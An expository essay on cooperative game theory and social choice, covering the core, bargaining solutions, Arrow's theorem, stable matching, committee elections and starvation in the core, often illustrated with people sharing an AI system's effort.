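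Further axioms can narrow the choice. In his paper on Nash bargaining, Kıbrıs shows that only the Shapley–Shubik rule is ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric and satisfies a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this weak form, removing options must not change the selected outcome as long as that outcome, the fallback and all the frontier points used in the rule's construction remain available. He interprets these points as a version of dictatorship by groups instead of individuals. I don't find the axiom very persuasive as an independent reason for the rule, because it is hard to see why those points should matter to anyone who doesn't already accept the construction.

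Few people use these rules, partly for practical reasons. The formulas are limits of sequences, and applying them requires knowing the whole frontier. Kıbrıs makes progress with three people by relabelling every problem into a standard form in which the Shapley–Shubik rule equalises utilities, but nobody had a comparably useful form for four or more people when he wrote. An analyst would also have to explain why the rules give a recommendation for three people but not for two.

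These rules also ignore what smaller groups can do. Suppose persons 1 and 2 could leave and use a smaller system worth as much to each of them as 40% of the shared AI's effort. The Shapley–Shubik rule uses only the fallback and what all three can achieve together, so it still gives each person a third. Persons 1 and 2 would block that. Ordinal bargaining rules therefore don't always choose an outcome in the core.

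### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns a more demanding task than picking one outcome. The goal is a *social ranking*, which compares every pair of options and is transitive, so that if society ranks x above y and y above z, it ranks x above z. In the version that Hall and colleagues give, there are at least three options, and the rule has to produce a social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. No rule can do this and meet all of these conditions:

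- *Unanimity*: if everybody prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's preferences always decide the social ranking.

Cardinal utilities don't help if we can't compare them between people. Hall and colleagues report that if we also require the ranking to be robust to small errors in the utilities, every remaining rule always follows one person. They mention two ways around this. One is to allow some comparison between people. Amartya Sen showed that more rules become possible once we can say, for instance, who is worse off. The other is to let the ranking also depend on a benchmark outcome, which leads to Nash's product of gains. The benchmark serves as a fallback, but the product of gains still needs cardinal utilities. By Shapley's argument,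 a fallback is not enough to find a compromise from the two people's rankings alone.

The core doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it doesn't produce a social ranking. Blocking itself meets the independence condition: whether a group would gain by moving from x to y depends only on how its members rank x and y. But many pairs of outcomes remain unranked, and we cannot treat those pairs as ties. Take three plans for dividing the AI's effort:

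- Plan P gives each person 50%.
- Plan Q gives person 1 90% and person 2 10%.
- Plan R gives each person 40% and wastes the rest.

Both people prefer P to R, so P beats R. They disagree about P and Q and about Q and R, so those pairs are unranked. If "unranked" meant "equally good", Q would be as good as both P and R, so P could not be better than R. Arrow's theorem requires every pair to be ranked, but the core leaves some pairs unranked.

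The core also uses information that Arrow's framework leaves out, which is what each group can do. If a pair of people gains the power to enforce an option, the core can change even though nobody's ranking has. This makes the core more informative in some situations, but it does not prevent cycles. As the earlier voting examples showed, majority rule with three options can leave no unblocked outcome. The core therefore escapes Arrow's theorem by sometimes returning too many outcomes and sometimes none.

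### Large markets

In some settings, the core leaves little undecided because groups can block almost every allocation. Economists have known this since 1881, when Francis Edgeworth studied traders who exchange goods they own. His benchmark was a *competitive allocation*, in which everybody buys the best bundle they can afford at given prices and supply equals demand. Serrano reports two modern versions of his result. In 1963, Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that competitive allocations are always in the core, and that if we keep adding copies of every trader, some group eventually blocks any other allocation. In 1964, Aumann proved that the core and the competitive allocations are the same when there is a continuum of traders, each too small to affect the market.

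Adding traders narrows the core, as a small example shows. Half the traders own one unit of good X each, and the other half own one unit of good Y each. Everyone ranks bundles by the product of the two amounts. In an efficient allocation that treats identical traders alike, each X-owner gets t units of each good and each Y-owner gets 1 − t units of each. At competitive prices the goods exchange one for one, so t = ½.

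With one trader of each type, the core is every t from 0 to 1, as in the effort-sharing example. Suppose instead there are two of each and t = 0.7, which favours the X-owners. One X-owner and both Y-owners can leave with one unit of X and two of Y. They give the X-owner 0.51 of X and 1.02 of Y, a product of 0.52 instead of 0.49. Each Y-owner gets 0.245 of X and 0.49 of Y, a product of 0.12 instead of 0.09. All three are better off, and the second X-owner has nobody to trade with.

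With r traders of each type, the hardest group to satisfy when t is high is all the Y-owners and all but one of the X-owners. This group blocks whenever t is more than 1/(1 + √((r − 1)/r)), and the lower limit is symmetrical.

| Traders of each type | Values of t in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.414 to 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.449 to 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

None of this requires comparing one trader's utility with another's, and replacing the product with any increasing function of it would give the same table. The result comes from competition between identical traders, since an X-owner who insists on a high t can be replaced by another. It also depends on who owns what at the start, because ownership determines what a group can take when it leaves.

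### Stable matching

Real rankings from the markets that match doctors to hospitals provide evidence on the size of the core. In the United States, a central clearinghouse filled about 20,000 junior posts a year in the late 1990s. Applicants rank the training programmes where they had interviews, programmes rank the applicants, and an algorithm produces a matching. A matching is *stable* if no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to what they got. When each programme has one post, the stable matchings are exactly the core, because any group that could do better includes a pair that could do better alone.

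There can be more than one stable matching. Here are the rankings of three doctors and two hospitals with one post each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | H | K | |
| Doctor 2 | K | H | |
| Doctor 3 | H | K | |
| Hospital H | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 1 |
| Hospital K | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |

With doctor 3 left out for now, if doctor 1 goes to H and doctor 2 to K, both doctors get their first choice, so neither will join a blocking pair. If they swap, both hospitals get their first choice, so that matching is stable too. The core contains both matchings, but the doctors prefer the first and the hospitals prefer the second.

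When doctor 3 enters the market, the doctors' favourite matching is no longer stable, because doctor 3 has no job and hospital H prefers doctor 3 to doctor 1. Only the hospitals' favourite is still stable, so the hospitals benefit from the competition even though doctor 3 remains unmatched. Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno proved a much more general result for large markets with random rankings. If one side has even one more participant than the other, nearly everyone has the same partner in every stable matching, and the shorter side ranks its partners much higher than the longer side ranks its own.

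The choice between stable matchings became a public controversy in the 1990s, when medical students suspected that the American clearinghouse favoured employers. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson designed a new algorithm that favours applicants as far as stability allows. They compared it with the old one on the rankings people submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. The results differed in the direction theory predicts, but only slightly, because there were very few stable matchings. The clearinghouse first used the new algorithm in March 1998.

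Some applicants are couples who want posts near each other, and some posts depend on others, so the standard theorems don't strictly apply. Roth and Peranson therefore also ran computations on simpler artificial markets. They found that if each applicant interviews for only a few posts, the set of stable matchings shrinks as the market grows, even when people's preferences are unrelated. If the number of interviews per applicant grows with the market, the set doesn't shrink in this way.

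Short lists plausibly keep the core small because two stable matchings differ by a closed chain of swaps, like the one between doctors 1 and 2. In a large market where everybody lists only a few posts, an applicant who loses a post will often find a vacancy or reach the end of their list before the chain closes. Lists are short because interviews take time and money, so the core is small partly because people on the two sides know little about each other. The small core is still good evidence that a core computed from rankings alone can leave very little undecided.

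### One policy for everybody

In both kinds of market, a group can leave with something of its own. Traders take their goods, and a doctor and a hospital can sign a contract without anyone else's agreement. Traders and applicants also face competition, because anyone who asks for too much has close substitutes.

Sharing an AI's effort meets neither condition if the AI works for nobody unless everyone agrees. Even with a thousand people, no group that leaves someone out can secure any effort, so no such group can block a division of it. Each person's share can still be anywhere from nothing to everything. The core could shrink if people owned computing time that they could withdraw and pool with others, since the situation would then resemble an exchange economy.

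A single policy that applies to everybody is harder to fit into this picture. The proportional-share core lets a group take away a share of the probability, but adding copies of people doesn't shrink this core. If a group blocks a lottery, we can add everyone else who has the same utilities as one of its members. The larger group also blocks the lottery, because its share of the probability is higher and nobody in it has a new demand. So we only need to check groups that contain all the copies of each of their members, and the share of such a group is the same whether there is one copy of each person or a million.

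For example, suppose two equal-sized camps must choose a lottery over three statements. Statement X is worth 1 to the first camp and 0 to the second, Y is the reverse, and a compromise C is worth 0.8 to both. Each camp can claim half the probability for its favourite statement, which gives it an expected utility of 0.5. The core consists of the efficient lotteries that give both camps at least this much, so the first camp's expected utility can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.875. This range does not depend on how many people are in the camps.

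In the exchange economy, a group gained by leaving out one of the X-owners, because each extra X-owner brought more of a good that was already plentiful but wanted a share of everything. Under a common policy, an extra member with the same preferences takes nothing from the group, so like-minded people never compete. Adding people with different preferences can still rule out some lotteries, but a large population does not by itself make the core small.

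## Picking one outcome, or repairing an empty core

Someone who has to act needs a single outcome, but the core may contain a wide range of outcomes or none. There are several ways to deal with each problem, and they all use information that isn't needed to define the core.

### Bargaining solutions

Nash's solution maximises the product of people's gains over their fallbacks. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed its best-known rival in 1975. Their solution selects the efficient outcome that gives everyone the same fraction of their *ideal gain*, the most a person could gain if everybody else got only their fallback.

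If two people's utilities equal their shares of an AI's effort, both solutions select the even split. Now suppose person 1 only has enough work for half of the AI's effort, so their utility stops rising at ½. Nash's solution is still the even split. But the ideal gains are now ½ and 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives person 2 twice as much utility as person 1, with ⅓ of the effort going to person 1 and ⅔ to person 2. Person 1 gets less because they have no use for more than half of the effort, even though neither solution gave them more than half before.

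In the earlier example with plans worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), adding a plan worth (100, 70) made person 2 lose 5 under Nash's solution. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both people gain. Each person's ideal gain stays at 100, so the solution moves from (75, 75) to a lottery worth about 77 to each person.

Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution don't change when each person's utility undergoes a separate affine rescaling, so they need cardinal utilities but no comparisons between people. A curved transformation can change both. For example, let x be person 1's share. If person 2's utility changes from 1 − x to √(1 − x), person 1's share rises from ½ to ⅔ under Nash's solution and to 0.62 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

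With three or more people, both solutions can select an outcome outside the core, as the Shapley–Shubik rule can. In the earlier example, persons 1 and 2 could leave for a smaller system worth as much to each of them as 40% of the AI's effort. Both solutions give everyone a third, so the pair would block. We could instead maximise Nash's product over the core. The pair blocks only if both members gain, so giving either of them 40% is enough to prevent it. The maximisation then gives two answers, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and someone would still have to choose between them.

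### The inner core

The λ-transfer procedure weights people's utilities and pretends that they can transfer them. Myerson, in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory*, points out that this method can extend any solution for games with transferable utility to games without it. Applied to the core, it gives the *inner core*. A feasible list of payoffs a is in the inner core if there are positive weights λᵢ such that, for every group S,

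Σ λᵢaᵢ ≥ v_λ(S), summed over the members of S,

where v_λ(S) is the largest weighted total that S can secure. The inner core is part of the core, because a group that could make all its members better off could also reach a larger weighted total.

In the example with the smaller system, any split that gives all three people something requires equal weights, since otherwise moving effort to a person with a larger weight would raise the weighted total. Persons 1 and 2 can secure 0.4 each by leaving, so the inner core requires them to get at least 0.8 between them, while the core only requires one of them to get at least 0.4. For example, (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) is in the core because person 1 would lose by leaving. The inner core excludes it because person 2 would gain enough to compensate person 1, even though person 2 can't transfer utility in the smaller system.

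The inner core is also not ordinally invariant. With two people whose utilities equal their shares, it contains every split that uses all the effort. Cubing both utilities preserves each person's ranking, but the weighted total λ₁x³ + λ₂(1 − x)³, where x is the first person's share, is then largest at x = 0 or x = 1. Unless lotteries are available, the inner core now contains only the two splits that give one person everything.

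### How the nucleolus measures losses

When people can pay one another, the nucleolus selects a single point from any non-empty core by minimising the dissatisfaction of groups, starting with the most dissatisfied.

Suppose three neighbours can save €12 by sharing equipment, persons 1 and 2 can save €6 without person 3, and no other smaller group can save anything. The core contains every division of the €12 that gives persons 1 and 2 at least €6 between them and gives nobody a negative amount. The nucleolus gives persons 1 and 2 €4.50 each and person 3 €3. Persons 1 and 2 together get €3 more than they could save as a pair, and person 3 gets €3 more than they could save alone.

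But the pair has to divide its €3 between two people. The *per-capita* nucleolus divides each group's dissatisfaction by the number of its members. It selects (5, 5, 2), where the pair is €2 per person ahead of its fallback and person 3 is also €2 ahead.

*TU-games with utilities* (Dornai and Pintér, 2024) generalises this by applying a separate increasing function to each group's dissatisfaction. If every group has the same function, the nucleolus doesn't change, because the order of the dissatisfactions stays the same. If the functions differ, the nucleolus can change. The core stays the same as long as each function turns zero into zero, because it depends only on whether a group's dissatisfaction is positive. So choosing the nucleolus means deciding how to compare one group's loss with another's, and the €12 game gives no reason to count per group instead of per person.

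### Normalising utilities

Another approach is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale and add them up. *Range normalisation* divides each person's utilities by the gap between their best and worst options. *Variance normalisation* divides them by their standard deviation across the options. The two can disagree, as in this example with four equally weighted options:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum with range normalisation | Sum with variance normalisation |
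|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people's utilities have a range of 10, so range normalisation gives them equal weight and selects B. Person 1 likes only one option very much, so their utilities have a lower standard deviation, 4.2 compared with 5 for person 2. Variance normalisation therefore gives person 1's preferences more weight and selects A.

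Multiplying person 2's original numbers by a thousand would change neither result. But choosing a standard scale compares people's utilities. Range normalisation, the zero-one rule that Hausman called unfair, assumes that the step from worst to best matters equally for everyone. Variance normalisation makes the same assumption about a typical difference between options.

Both methods also depend on which options are on the list. If we remove C, which neither method selected, variance normalisation switches from A to B (2.34 against 2.22). If we instead add an option E that is terrible for person 2, worth −10 to them and 0 to person 1, person 2's range doubles, which halves the weight of their preferences among the other options. Range normalisation then switches from B to A (1.0 against 0.6).

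Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) objects more broadly to building an AI that does what a group wants, because individuals get no special influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. Normalisation doesn't solve this. Suppose nine people value an AI that persecutes a tenth at 1, an AI that leaves the tenth person alone at 0.8, and having no AI at 0. The tenth person values these options at 0, 1 and ½ respectively. Everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 1, yet persecution wins with a total of 9 against 8.2. Under the core, the result depends on the fallback. The tenth person blocks persecution if they can insist on having no AI, but may be unable to stop it if the others can go ahead without them.

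### Selections that stay ordinal

Other rules keep utilities ordinal and use information about goods instead. They can therefore select a compromise between two people, which an ordinal rule that uses only utilities cannot do.

Suppose person 1 owns four units of good X and one of good Y, and person 2 owns three units of Y. Both rank bundles by the product of the two amounts. In every efficient outcome, person 1 gets t units of each good and person 2 gets 4 − t units of each. Person 1's own goods have a product of 4, so they refuse any t below 2. Person 2's have a product of 0, so the core is every t from 2 to 4. Three ordinal rules select the following outcomes:

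| Rule | Extra information | t |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | Who owns what | 2.5 |
| Egalitarian equivalence | A reference bundle | 2 |
| Ordinal Shapley value, in units of X and Y together | Who owns what and a reference bundle | 2.63 |
| Ordinal Shapley value, in units of X | Who owns what and a reference good | 2.24 |

In the competitive equilibrium, the goods exchange one for one. Person 1 owns five units in total and ends up with 2.5 of each.

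*Egalitarian equivalence*, which Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler introduced in 1978, selects an efficient outcome that everyone finds as good as one common reference bundle. Two people with the same tastes must get equally good bundles, whoever owned the goods at the start. Here person 1 gets exactly their fallback, so they would have blocked this outcome if they had owned slightly more.

David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein's *ordinal Shapley value* measures gains in amounts of a reference good or bundle. With two people, each must be as well off as if they had kept their own goods and received the same extra amount of the reference. If the reference is one unit of X plus one of Y, that extra amount is about 0.53. Person 1 then gets 2.63 units of each good, which they value as much as 4.53 of X and 1.53 of Y. If the reference is X alone, person 1 gets only 2.24 of each, because extra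 X is especially useful to person 2, who starts with none.

Replacing either person's product with any increasing function of it would leave the table unchanged. But the choice of reference matters, as the last two rows show. Counting a unit of X for person 1 as equal to a unit of X for person 2 avoids comparing their utilities, but it still has to be justified to both of them.

Competitive equilibrium has an advantage here because a stricter blocking test singles it out. In the *fuzzy core*, people can join a blocking group with only a fraction of their goods. *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* (Song, Liu and Cui, 2026) reports Jean-Pierre Aubin's result that, under standard convexity assumptions, the fuzzy core contains exactly the competitive outcomes.

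The outcome at t = 3 is in the ordinary core, but it can be blocked if person 1 joins with half their goods and person 2 joins with everything. This is equivalent to a group with one copy of person 1 and two copies of person 2, who together own four units of X and seven of Y. The group can give person 1 2.4 units of X and 4.2 of Y, which raises the product of their holdings from 9 to 10.08. Each copy of person 2 gets 0.8 units of X and 1.4 of Y, which raises their product from 1 to 1.12.

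Matching markets have a selection rule that doesn't require goods. Suppose three doctors and three hospitals have three stable matchings. The doctors all get their first choice in one, their second in another and their third in the last, while the hospitals get their third, second and first. The *median stable matching* gives each doctor the middle one of their three partners, so everyone on both sides gets their second choice. Chung-Piaw Teo and Jay Sethuraman proved in 1998 that assigning medians always produces a stable matching. The rule uses only rankings, but if there are just two stable matchings, as in the earlier example with two doctors, there is no middle one.

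### Slack in utility

Selection rules for the core can't help when the core is empty. Suppose three people choose between A, B and C by majority, with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Person 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Every option has a majority that blocks it. The *ε-core* lets a group block an option only if every member gains more than ε. *Multiplicative slack* instead requires every member's utility to rise by more than a given factor. The next table shows how much of each kind of slack would keep each option from being blocked.

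| Option | Blocked by | Members' gains | ε needed | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persons 2 and 3, with C | 7 and 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B | Persons 1 and 3, with A | 4 and 8 | 4 | 1.67 |
| C | Persons 1 and 2, with B | 6 and 3 | 3 | 1.43 |

The smallest ε that leaves any option unblocked is 2, and it selects A. If we multiply person 3's utilities by ten, their gain from moving from A to C rises from 2 to 20. Leaving A unblocked now takes an ε of 7, so the smallest ε that leaves any option unblocked is 3, which selects C. Using one ε for everybody treats a gain of 2 for person 3 as equal to a gain of 2 for person 2. We could give each person a separate ε in their own units, but then someone has to decide which amounts are equally small.

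A factor of 1.25 also selects A, and multiplying person 3's utilities by ten doesn't change that. But multiplicative slack requires a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to all of person 2's utilities, moving from C to B raises their utility from 17 to 20, a factor of only 1.18, and C becomes the easiest option to protect.

When people can pay one another, ε is the amount of money a group must gain in total before it can block. Kaneko and Wooders note that the nucleolus belongs to every non-empty ε-core. In their majority-vote example, where the core is empty, the nucleolus gives each pair 3⅓ less than it could secure, and 3⅓ is the smallest ε for which the ε-core is non-empty.

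### Requiring larger groups

Slack can also come from requiring a larger group to block, which needs neither a common unit nor a zero for utility. In the majority cycle, each blocking group has two of the three people, so if blocking takes more than two thirds of the votes, all three options are in the core. The same threshold works for any number of voters choosing among three options. Each group that meets it leaves out fewer than a third of the voters, so any three such groups share a member, and the condition of Ishikawa and Nakamura guarantees a non-empty core. With m options, the same argument requires more than (m − 1)/m of the votes. For a hundred options that is over 99%, close to unanimity.

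When the core is empty, choosing several options instead of one helps. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) explains a proof by Song, Nguyen and Lin that every election with ranked preferences has a set of at most five candidates such that no majority prefers any other candidate to every member of the set. In the cycle, A and B are enough, since only person 3 prefers C to both.

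The committee core entitles each group of voters to seats in proportion to its size. With approval ballots it is never empty, but with rankings it can be. Suppose six voters elect three candidates, so any two voters are entitled to one seat. Each voter cares only about their favourite winner. Voters 1 to 3 rank a, b and c above d, e and f, and their rankings of a, b and c form a majority cycle. Voters 4 to 6 rank d, e and f above a, b and c, with a majority cycle among d, e and f. Any committee of three contains at most one candidate from one of these cycles. If that candidate is a, for example, two of voters 1 to 3 prefer c and are entitled to a seat for c, so the committee is not in the core.

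To repair this, we can multiply the required group size by a factor γ. A group that wants to replace a committee of k candidates with a set T then needs more than γ · |T| · n/k voters. Researchers have been lowering the factor that guarantees a suitable committee:

| Preferences | Earlier factors | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ballots | 16, 3.651, 2 | 1 (the exact core) |
| Any ranking of committees in which extra members never hurt | 32 | 6.24 |

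For approval ballots, *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (Gao, Sun and Vondrák, 2025) obtained an approximation factor of 3.651, and Becker and colleagues proved that a committee in the exact core always exists. Their theorem is stronger than the core requires, since no group can block the committee even if blocking takes only more than n/(k + 1) voters per seat. With three seats, that is more than a quarter of the voters per seat instead of a third.

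The result for rankings is from Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*. No factor below 2 always works for rankings, so the best possible one is somewhere between 2 and 6.24. Their method adapts the *Lindahl equilibrium*, in which each person faces personal prices for public goods. It works roughly as follows:

1. Every voter has the same random income and chooses the best committee they can afford at their personal prices. The random incomes make demand change smoothly with prices, so cardinal utilities aren't needed for an equilibrium to exist.
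2. The equilibrium gives fractional amounts of many committees. Rounding turns these into a lottery over actual committees. A single committee may represent only some of the voters, but each voter has at least a 94% chance of being represented by the committee drawn.
3. On average, the committees therefore represent at least 94% of voters, so at least one of them must represent that many. The procedure picks such a committee, using about 76% of the budget.
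4. The procedure repeats for the remaining voters with about a quarter of the previous budget, and so on, and then merges the committees.

The number of unrepresented voters shrinks faster than the budget, which limits the total number who could want any given alternative. This version gives a factor of 6.67, and a more careful one gives 6.24. A version that runs in polynomial time when there are few alternatives to compare gives 11.6.

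A factor of 6.24 is a weak guarantee for small committees. With 100 voters and ten seats, ten voters would normally be entitled to one seat, but with this factor a group needs 63 voters to claim one seat and can never claim two. With six seats or fewer, even all the voters together are too few to block a committee, so every committee meets the guarantee, including one that everybody dislikes.

Song and Nguyen also offer a lottery with a stronger factor of 2, which applies to groups of voters whom the chosen committee represents. Each voter has at least a 63% chance of being represented. This guarantee needs only ordinal preferences because it concerns the probability of being represented, not expected utility.

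Counting voters can also help choose from a core that isn't empty. Berker and colleagues define the *sizewise-least core*, which contains the committees whose strongest objection falls furthest short of the support it needs. In their earlier example with six voters and three seats, the committee {c₂, c₄, c₅} is in it. A proposal to replace this committee with a single candidate needs two voters and has none, and every larger proposal is at least three voters short. This rule is ordinal, but it counts a voter who would gain a little the same as one who would gain a lot.

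## What decides the outcome when utilities are not compared

In the effort-sharing example, neither person could get anything alone, so the core contained every split. Suppose instead that each has an older system to fall back on. Person 1 likes theirs as much as 40% of the shared AI's effort, and person 2 likes theirs as much as 30%. Person 1 now blocks any split that gives them a share x below 0.4, and person 2 blocks any x above 0.7. The core shrinks to the splits with x from 0.4 to 0.7.

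| Person 1's fallback | Person 2's fallback | Values of x in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | exactly 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Improving someone's fallback removes the splits that are worst for that person. In the last row, the fallbacks add up to more than the AI can provide, so the two people do better apart.

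Each person compares an outcome only with their own fallback, so ordinal utilities are enough. But the conflict is now settled by people's fallbacks rather than by comparing their gains, as a utilitarian would, and this can favour a different person. Suppose person 1 uses the AI to plan holidays and has the older system, while person 2 uses it to manage an illness and has nothing else. The core then runs from 0.4 to 1. Person 2 would probably gain more from the AI's help, but the core guarantees them nothing because they have no alternative.

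A person's fallback can also depend on what others would do. If person 1 could disable person 2's older system, person 2's fallback would drop from 0.3 to 0, and the upper end of the core would rise from 0.7 to 1. Kaneko and Wooders give two definitions of what a group can secure when outsiders may try to hurt it. The first requires a single plan that secures the outcome whatever the outsiders do, while the second lets the group use a different plan for each thing they might do.

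For example, suppose two people each choose to work in the morning or the afternoon, and the connection is slow if they choose the same time. If person 2 wants to hurt person 1, person 1 can count on only a slow connection when choosing first, but can count on a fast one when choosing after seeing what person 2 does. Neither definition compares utilities, but they give person 1 different fallbacks.

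### Strength of preference

In the majority vote without payments, x was the only outcome in the core, and y was worth 15 to person 3. If y were worth 15,000 to person 3, the core would be the same, since persons 1 and 2 would still be a majority who prefer x.

The larger number may only reflect a change of scale, as a defender of the core can point out, but it may also reflect a change in person 3's circumstances. Suppose y is a clinic near person 3's home that used to be a convenience and that they now need to stay alive. They still rank x and y as they did before. Their choices between lotteries could reveal part of the change, because they might now accept a serious risk of losing their house to get the clinic. Comparing how much the clinic matters to person 3 with how much x matters to the other two would take a further step. The ordinal core uses neither the lottery choices nor the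 comparison between people.

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, argues that rankings give too little information for judging distribution, since votes do not show who is badly off. Under Arrow's conditions, a rule can't fill this gap with facts about the outcomes themselves, such as how unequal incomes are, because only people's rankings of the outcomes may count. Refusing to compare people's utilities avoids a difficult philosophical problem, but as the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* points out, it also rules out any interesting conclusions about inequality.

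Sen adds that majority rule works especially badly when people divide something and each wants as much as possible. If three people divide a cake by majority vote, two of them can block equal thirds by taking half each. The third can then offer one of them 60% and keep 40%. Some pair can always do better at the other person's expense, so the core is empty.

The comparisons Sen wants don't have to be precise. He thinks we can be confident that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing how to match everyone's utilities one for one. Suppose we know only that a unit of one person's utility is worth between half and twice a unit of anyone else's. If one person gains a unit and three others lose a unit each, the losses are worth at least 1.5 times the gain, so the total falls. If only one other person loses a unit, we can't tell whether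 the total rises or falls. Sen calls this kind of rough comparison *partial comparability*.

In the core, the outcome of the same case depends on power. If Nero can burn Rome, and the Romans can neither stop him nor pay him not to, burning Rome is the only outcome in the core. If they can stop him, the only outcome in the core is that Rome survives.

Sen prefers to compare people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, rather than only their pleasure or desires. People who live with lasting deprivation may learn to want only what seems possible, so they can be satisfied even though they are badly off. This is a problem for adding up satisfaction, and it can affect the core too, since someone who has stopped wanting to leave a bad arrangement won't join a group that would leave it.

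Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even if we can compare both levels and differences of utility, the available rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues.

### Starvation in the core

The most serious consequence of relying on fallbacks is that people can starve in a core outcome even when there is enough food for everyone. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, study farmers with the same skills and tastes but different amounts of land. They drop the standard assumption in theories of competitive markets that everybody could survive without trading.

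Suppose there are 100 people. Each plot of land produces enough food for one person, and each person can farm up to four plots. Forty people own five plots each, and the other sixty own none. The 200 plots could feed everyone twice over.

The owners can farm 160 plots themselves, which leaves 40 plots and work for ten landless people. Sixty landless people compete for these ten jobs, so the wage falls to the food from one plot, the least that keeps a worker alive. Ten of them survive, fifty starve, and each owner eats the food from 4.75 plots.

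This outcome is in the core. The landless can produce nothing by themselves. An owner who hired one of the starving would have to pay them enough to live on, which current workers already get, so no owner would gain.

No allocation in the core lets everyone survive, either. The sixty landless people would need the food from at least 60 plots, leaving the owners with an average of 3.5 plots' worth each. At least one owner would therefore get no more than 3.5, and could block the allocation by farming four of their own plots alone.

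Coles and Hammond prove that competitive equilibria are still in the core when some people starve. Under some further assumptions, the core of a market with a continuum of people still contains only competitive equilibria. So the competition between many traders that makes the core small in large markets does not protect people who have nothing to trade.

One defence of the core is that its stability was never meant as a standard of justice. This is a good defence if the core is used as a prediction, because the landless in this example would be unable to do better for themselves. It doesn't help someone who has to choose an outcome and justifies the choice by its membership in the core. Kaneko and Wooders similarly argue that the Shapley value's symmetric treatment of people doesn't ensure equity, "since the game itself may be inequitable".

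A stronger defence is that a society can settle people's rights first and then apply the core. If everyone in the example owned two plots, each person could produce enough food for two people without anyone's help. The only core outcome would then give everybody that amount. Coles and Hammond show that, in their model, redistributing land can always ensure survival when there is enough land and labour to feed everyone. A tax on land rent can do the same. In the example, a 50% tax could pay for one plot's worth of food per person and leave each owner with 3.5.

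Some well-meant policies do not improve the fallbacks of the poor. In the same model, a food subsidy paid for by taxes on rent or wages saves nobody from starving. The market price of food rises by the amount of the subsidy, so consumers pay what they paid before, and the starving still have no income. This result depends on the assumption that farming uses land and labour in fixed proportions.

### Trading across issues

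People who decide several issues together can show how much they care about each one. Suppose two colleagues share an AI that can write one report on Monday and one on Friday. Person 1 has the right to use it on Monday and person 2 on Friday. But each needs a report more on the other person's day than on their own.

| Monday | Friday | Person 1's ranking | Person 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Person 1 | 1st | 4th |
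| Person 2 | Person 1 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Person 1 | Person 2 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Person 2 | Person 2 | 4th | 1st |

Without an agreement, each uses their own day, which both rank third, below swapping. Each of the other two options would leave one of them worse off than having no agreement, so the swap is the only outcome in the core. This outcome reflects which day matters more to each person, even though nobody has compared their utilities.

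The trade shows only how important each person finds one issue relative to the other. If both reports became a thousand times more important to person 2, the table would stay the same. If both people cared more about Friday, person 2 would refuse to swap, however urgent person 1's report was. The trade also requires each person to control something the other wants. A landless farmer whose labour nobody needs has nothing to offer, and neither does person 3 in the majority vote when the only question is x or y.

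The agreement must also be binding. Person 1 gives up Monday first and has to trust person 2 to give up Friday.

Under majority rule, trading across issues can empty the core. Suppose the three voters also decide between w and z. Person 1 prefers w and cares more about this vote than about the first one. Persons 2 and 3 prefer z, but person 3 cares more about getting y. Separate votes would select x and z. The possible packages are then:

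| Package | Blocked by | With |
|---|---|---|
| x and z | Persons 1 and 3 | y and w |
| y and w | Persons 1 and 2 | x and w |
| x and w | Persons 2 and 3 | x and z |
| y and z | Persons 1 and 2 | x and z |

Persons 1 and 3 can each give up the issue they care less about, so person 3 can use the second vote to influence the first. But person 2 can then offer person 1 something better, and some group can overturn any package. This doesn't happen in the example with two colleagues, because neither can take away the other's day without permission.

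### Choosing the fallbacks

Someone who can choose the fallbacks can choose the outcome. In the effort-sharing example, fallbacks of 0.7 for person 1 and 0.3 for person 2 leave x = 0.7 as the only core outcome. A designer might pick these numbers because person 1 seems to need the AI more. The core would still involve no comparisons, but the designer would already have compared the two people and used the result to set their rights.

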